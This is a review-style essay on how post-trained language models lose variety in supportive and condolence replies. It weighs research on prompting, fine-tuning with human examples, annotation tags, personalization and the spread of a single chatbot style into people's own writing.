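Two of the studies discussed earlier seem to disagree about whether prompting can restore lost variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor across 12 topics and 15 models, and all five raised the measured variety. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. But Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the model itself.

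Each view is worded more broadly than its evidence supports. The only change Karouzos and colleagues made when the models answered was to suppress the Think models' step-by-step reasoning. This did not restore variety, and it made the models less accurate. The result shows that the reasoning format didn't cause the loss of variety, but it provides little evidence about prompts that ask for variety.

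Schaeffer and colleagues found more variety in the embeddings than in the ideas. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective rewordings. But the share of answers without an identifiable main idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. They did not test whether the answers were any good, and startling language that may be welcome in a poem could easily hurt in a condolence.

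*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, between stories written by base models and by their post-trained versions. Asking a post-trained model for several stories in the same conversation made them more varied, but not as varied as the base model's. So prompts can recover some of the variety that post-training removed, and Schaeffer and colleagues are right that this takes few resources and can be done now. Karouzos and colleagues also seem to be right that prompts alone don't restore all of it, although their own experiment didn't show this.

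Asking a model for several answers at once probably makes them more varied because the model can see the answers it has already written and avoid repeating them. It can't do this across separate conversations with two bereaved people, so even if a company tells its chatbot to be original, both people may get the same reply.

### Learning variety from human examples

If narrow examples make a model's replies more alike, broader examples might make them more varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han test this idea with a measure that has human variety built in as its baseline. They start with the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical:

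$$C=\sum_i p_i^2$$

The collision ratio divides the model's collision probability by that of people:

$$R=\frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{people}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as people, and a higher ratio means that it is less varied. Suppose people respond to a bereaved friend with sympathy 50% of the time, a question 30% of the time and practical help 20% of the time, which gives a collision probability of 0.38. If a model's proportions are 90%, 5% and 5%, its collision probability is about 0.82. The ratio is then about 2.1, so the model has less than half the effective variety of people.

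The researchers asked four small models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Training on only a few examples could make the ratio worse, as when the fourth model's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 early in training before it recovered.

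The collision probabilities of people's answers and the model's can differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's answers to the model's. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore have roughly human variety, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't inevitably cause mode collapse.

This is encouraging for supportive messages, but the evidence has gaps. A survey question has a short list of possible answers, while a condolence can be worded in many ways. The researchers got comparable results on longer texts when they replaced exact matches with a similarity score, but those texts were computer programs. They also did not test the effect of later preference tuning, which could remove the variety again.

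A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean the model gives the right replies. A model that offered practical help 50% of the time, sympathy 30% and questions 20% would have the same collision probability as the people in the example, even though that mix didn't match their preferences. The ratio doesn't measure whether each reply goes to someone who wants it, either.

#### Keeping the variety of the base model

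Springer and colleagues try to preserve the variety that a base model already has. During initial training, they put short tags before each passage describing features such as its topic, setting and characters. The model learns to write the tags first and then a text that fits them. In post-training, they show it tagged examples of good answers but don't train it on the tags. The model therefore learns to answer well while keeping its original range of things to write about.

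In a story-writing test, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the largest model's variety score from 8.56 to 6.88. With the tags, the score was 8.30, which closes about 85% of the gap. The tagged model also did as well as the ordinary one on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, the method worked much less well when the initial training had no tags, so companies can't simply add it to an existing chatbot. The models were also small (up to 2.5 billion parameters), and some of the varied stories were odd, such as one that begins with a soaring crime rate and an "alarming decline in the medical field".

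Nobody has tried this for comfort, but the tags could name tactics instead of settings and characters. A model might first write a tag such as "question" or "reappraisal" and then a reply that fits it. The probability of each tag would be learned from the ways people respond to each other in the model's training text. Because that text includes plenty of unkind responses and personal stories, developers would have to exclude some tags.

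#### Who would write the examples?

Each likely group of writers has drawbacks. Clinicians write careful replies but would reinforce the counselling conventions that the template already follows. Popular Reddit comments are far more varied, but two thirds of those in the template study included personal disclosures, so a model trained to imitate them would learn to make up personal experiences. Paid writers could write replies to order, but some would probably use a chatbot, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected had happened in their pilot.

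The most useful examples may be the hardest to get, because friends and relatives comfort each other mostly in private, and their messages make sense only to someone who knows the history. A developer could pay bereaved people, hospice volunteers, clergy and experienced peer supporters from many countries to write replies and explain when each kind is appropriate. This would be slow, but the survey results suggest that thousands of examples, rather than millions, might be enough to make a difference.

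Human examples would also contain faults. *HEART* suggests that readers sometimes find models more empathic because models avoid the hesitation, bluntness and emotional fatigue that can appear when people support each other. Someone would have to remove the unkind replies without also removing the unusual ones. If a single panel of judges did this, chatbots' replies could all come to reflect that panel's taste.

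### Fitting the reply to the person

Personalization could produce useful variety, because people would get different replies for a reason. The simplest way to personalize is to tell the model who the user is, but this can replace one stereotype with many. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 World Values Survey participants and asked the models to predict each person's answers.

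The profiles made the predictions more accurate for five of the seven models, but mostly by pulling them towards the typical answers of the person's group. For 81% of people, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's real answers were. When the researchers used another real member of the group instead of a model, the figure was about 50%, as expected. The correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's real answers rose only slightly, from 0.584 to 0.613.

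A chatbot may learn more about a person from a conversation than from a profile. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's figure fell from 81% to 32%. But its predictions also became less accurate than they had been with no information. A prediction can be far from the group's average because it captures the individual or because it is wrong, so the lower figure isn't clear evidence of a better fit. The study also tested opinions, not comfort. Still, a chatbot that knows only that someone is a 70-year-old widow from a religious region could suggest prayer to her, even if she gave it up decades ago.

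Giving the chatbot different characters has similar limits. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models detailed human profiles to act out and found that the characters fell into clusters, unlike real people. Fine-tuning models to play characters narrowed the range further. If a company offered a gentle listener, a blunt aunt and a practical neighbour, all three might comfort people in much the same way.

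The chatbot could instead ask what the person wants. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that learns from earlier users which preferences tend to go together. It asks a new user up to five questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers, and infers the preferences it hasn't asked about. Its replies matched 81% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 69% for a system trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions.

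These tests involved medicine, mathematics and everyday reasoning, and five questions would be too many for someone who has just come home from a funeral. Asking only "Do you want ideas, or do you want me to listen?" might provide most of the benefit. Everyone would get the same question, but the replies would then vary with their answers. The question would help less if people in shock don't know what they want, and a poor question can do harm. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn a user's preferences produced a worse fit than a generic reply.

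Memory is another possible remedy. In the four-week British trial, access to earlier chats did not make a model more engaging or helpful, but that model remembered what people had said and had no particular instructions to vary its support. The prompt that listed earlier tactics suggests that a chatbot could instead record what it has already tried and how it went. It could then avoid suggesting that the woman whose sister returned her last letter unopened write another one.

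### Variety in one model and variety among people

A model can vary its support within a conversation and still give everyone the same support. Suppose it asks a question in its first turn, validates in the second, offers another view in the third and gives advice in the fourth. Its stickiness would be zero even if a thousand people went through the same four steps. MINT rewards only a change from the previous turn, so it may replace a template for single replies with one for whole conversations. Ruling this out would require comparing replies across users, as the collision ratio does.

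Different companies' chatbots may also stay alike even if each becomes more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings increased variety within individual models more reliably than they increased differences between models, which didn't grow at all on one of their three measures. If every company used similar instructions, a second chatbot might not be much more useful for a second opinion than it is now.

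The effect on people's own writing is a separate question. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study it with a mathematical model. Each person $i$ has a preferred style $r_i$, the chatbot they all share has a style $q$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards the chatbot. Over time, a person's style settles at

$$a_i=(1-\lambda)\,r_i+\lambda q$$

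If two people feel the same pull, the difference between them is

$$a_1-a_2=(1-\lambda)(r_1-r_2)$$

Making a shared chatbot's style more varied doesn't help keep its users different from each other, because the chatbot's style cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose a woman's supportive messages are 80% stories and 20% questions, and her brother's are the reverse. They share a chatbot with an even mix, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so each of them moves halfway toward the chatbot's mix. Her share of stories falls to 65% and his rises to 35%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30. If the chatbot's mix were 90% stories instead, they would end up at 85% and 55%, so the gap would still be 30 points.

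In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, personalized chatbots can preserve differences in how people write if each chatbot learns partly from its own user's writing. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that people may conform more than is good for everyone, since each person gains from clear, polished language but doesn't count what others lose when a distinctive voice disappears. These results come from theory and simulations, and real people may resist conforming or do so only in some kinds of writing. Much would also depend on the type of personalization. A chatbot that adapts to a woman's own messages might help her keep her way of comforting people, while one that adapts to her age and country could draw her towards the style typical of that group.
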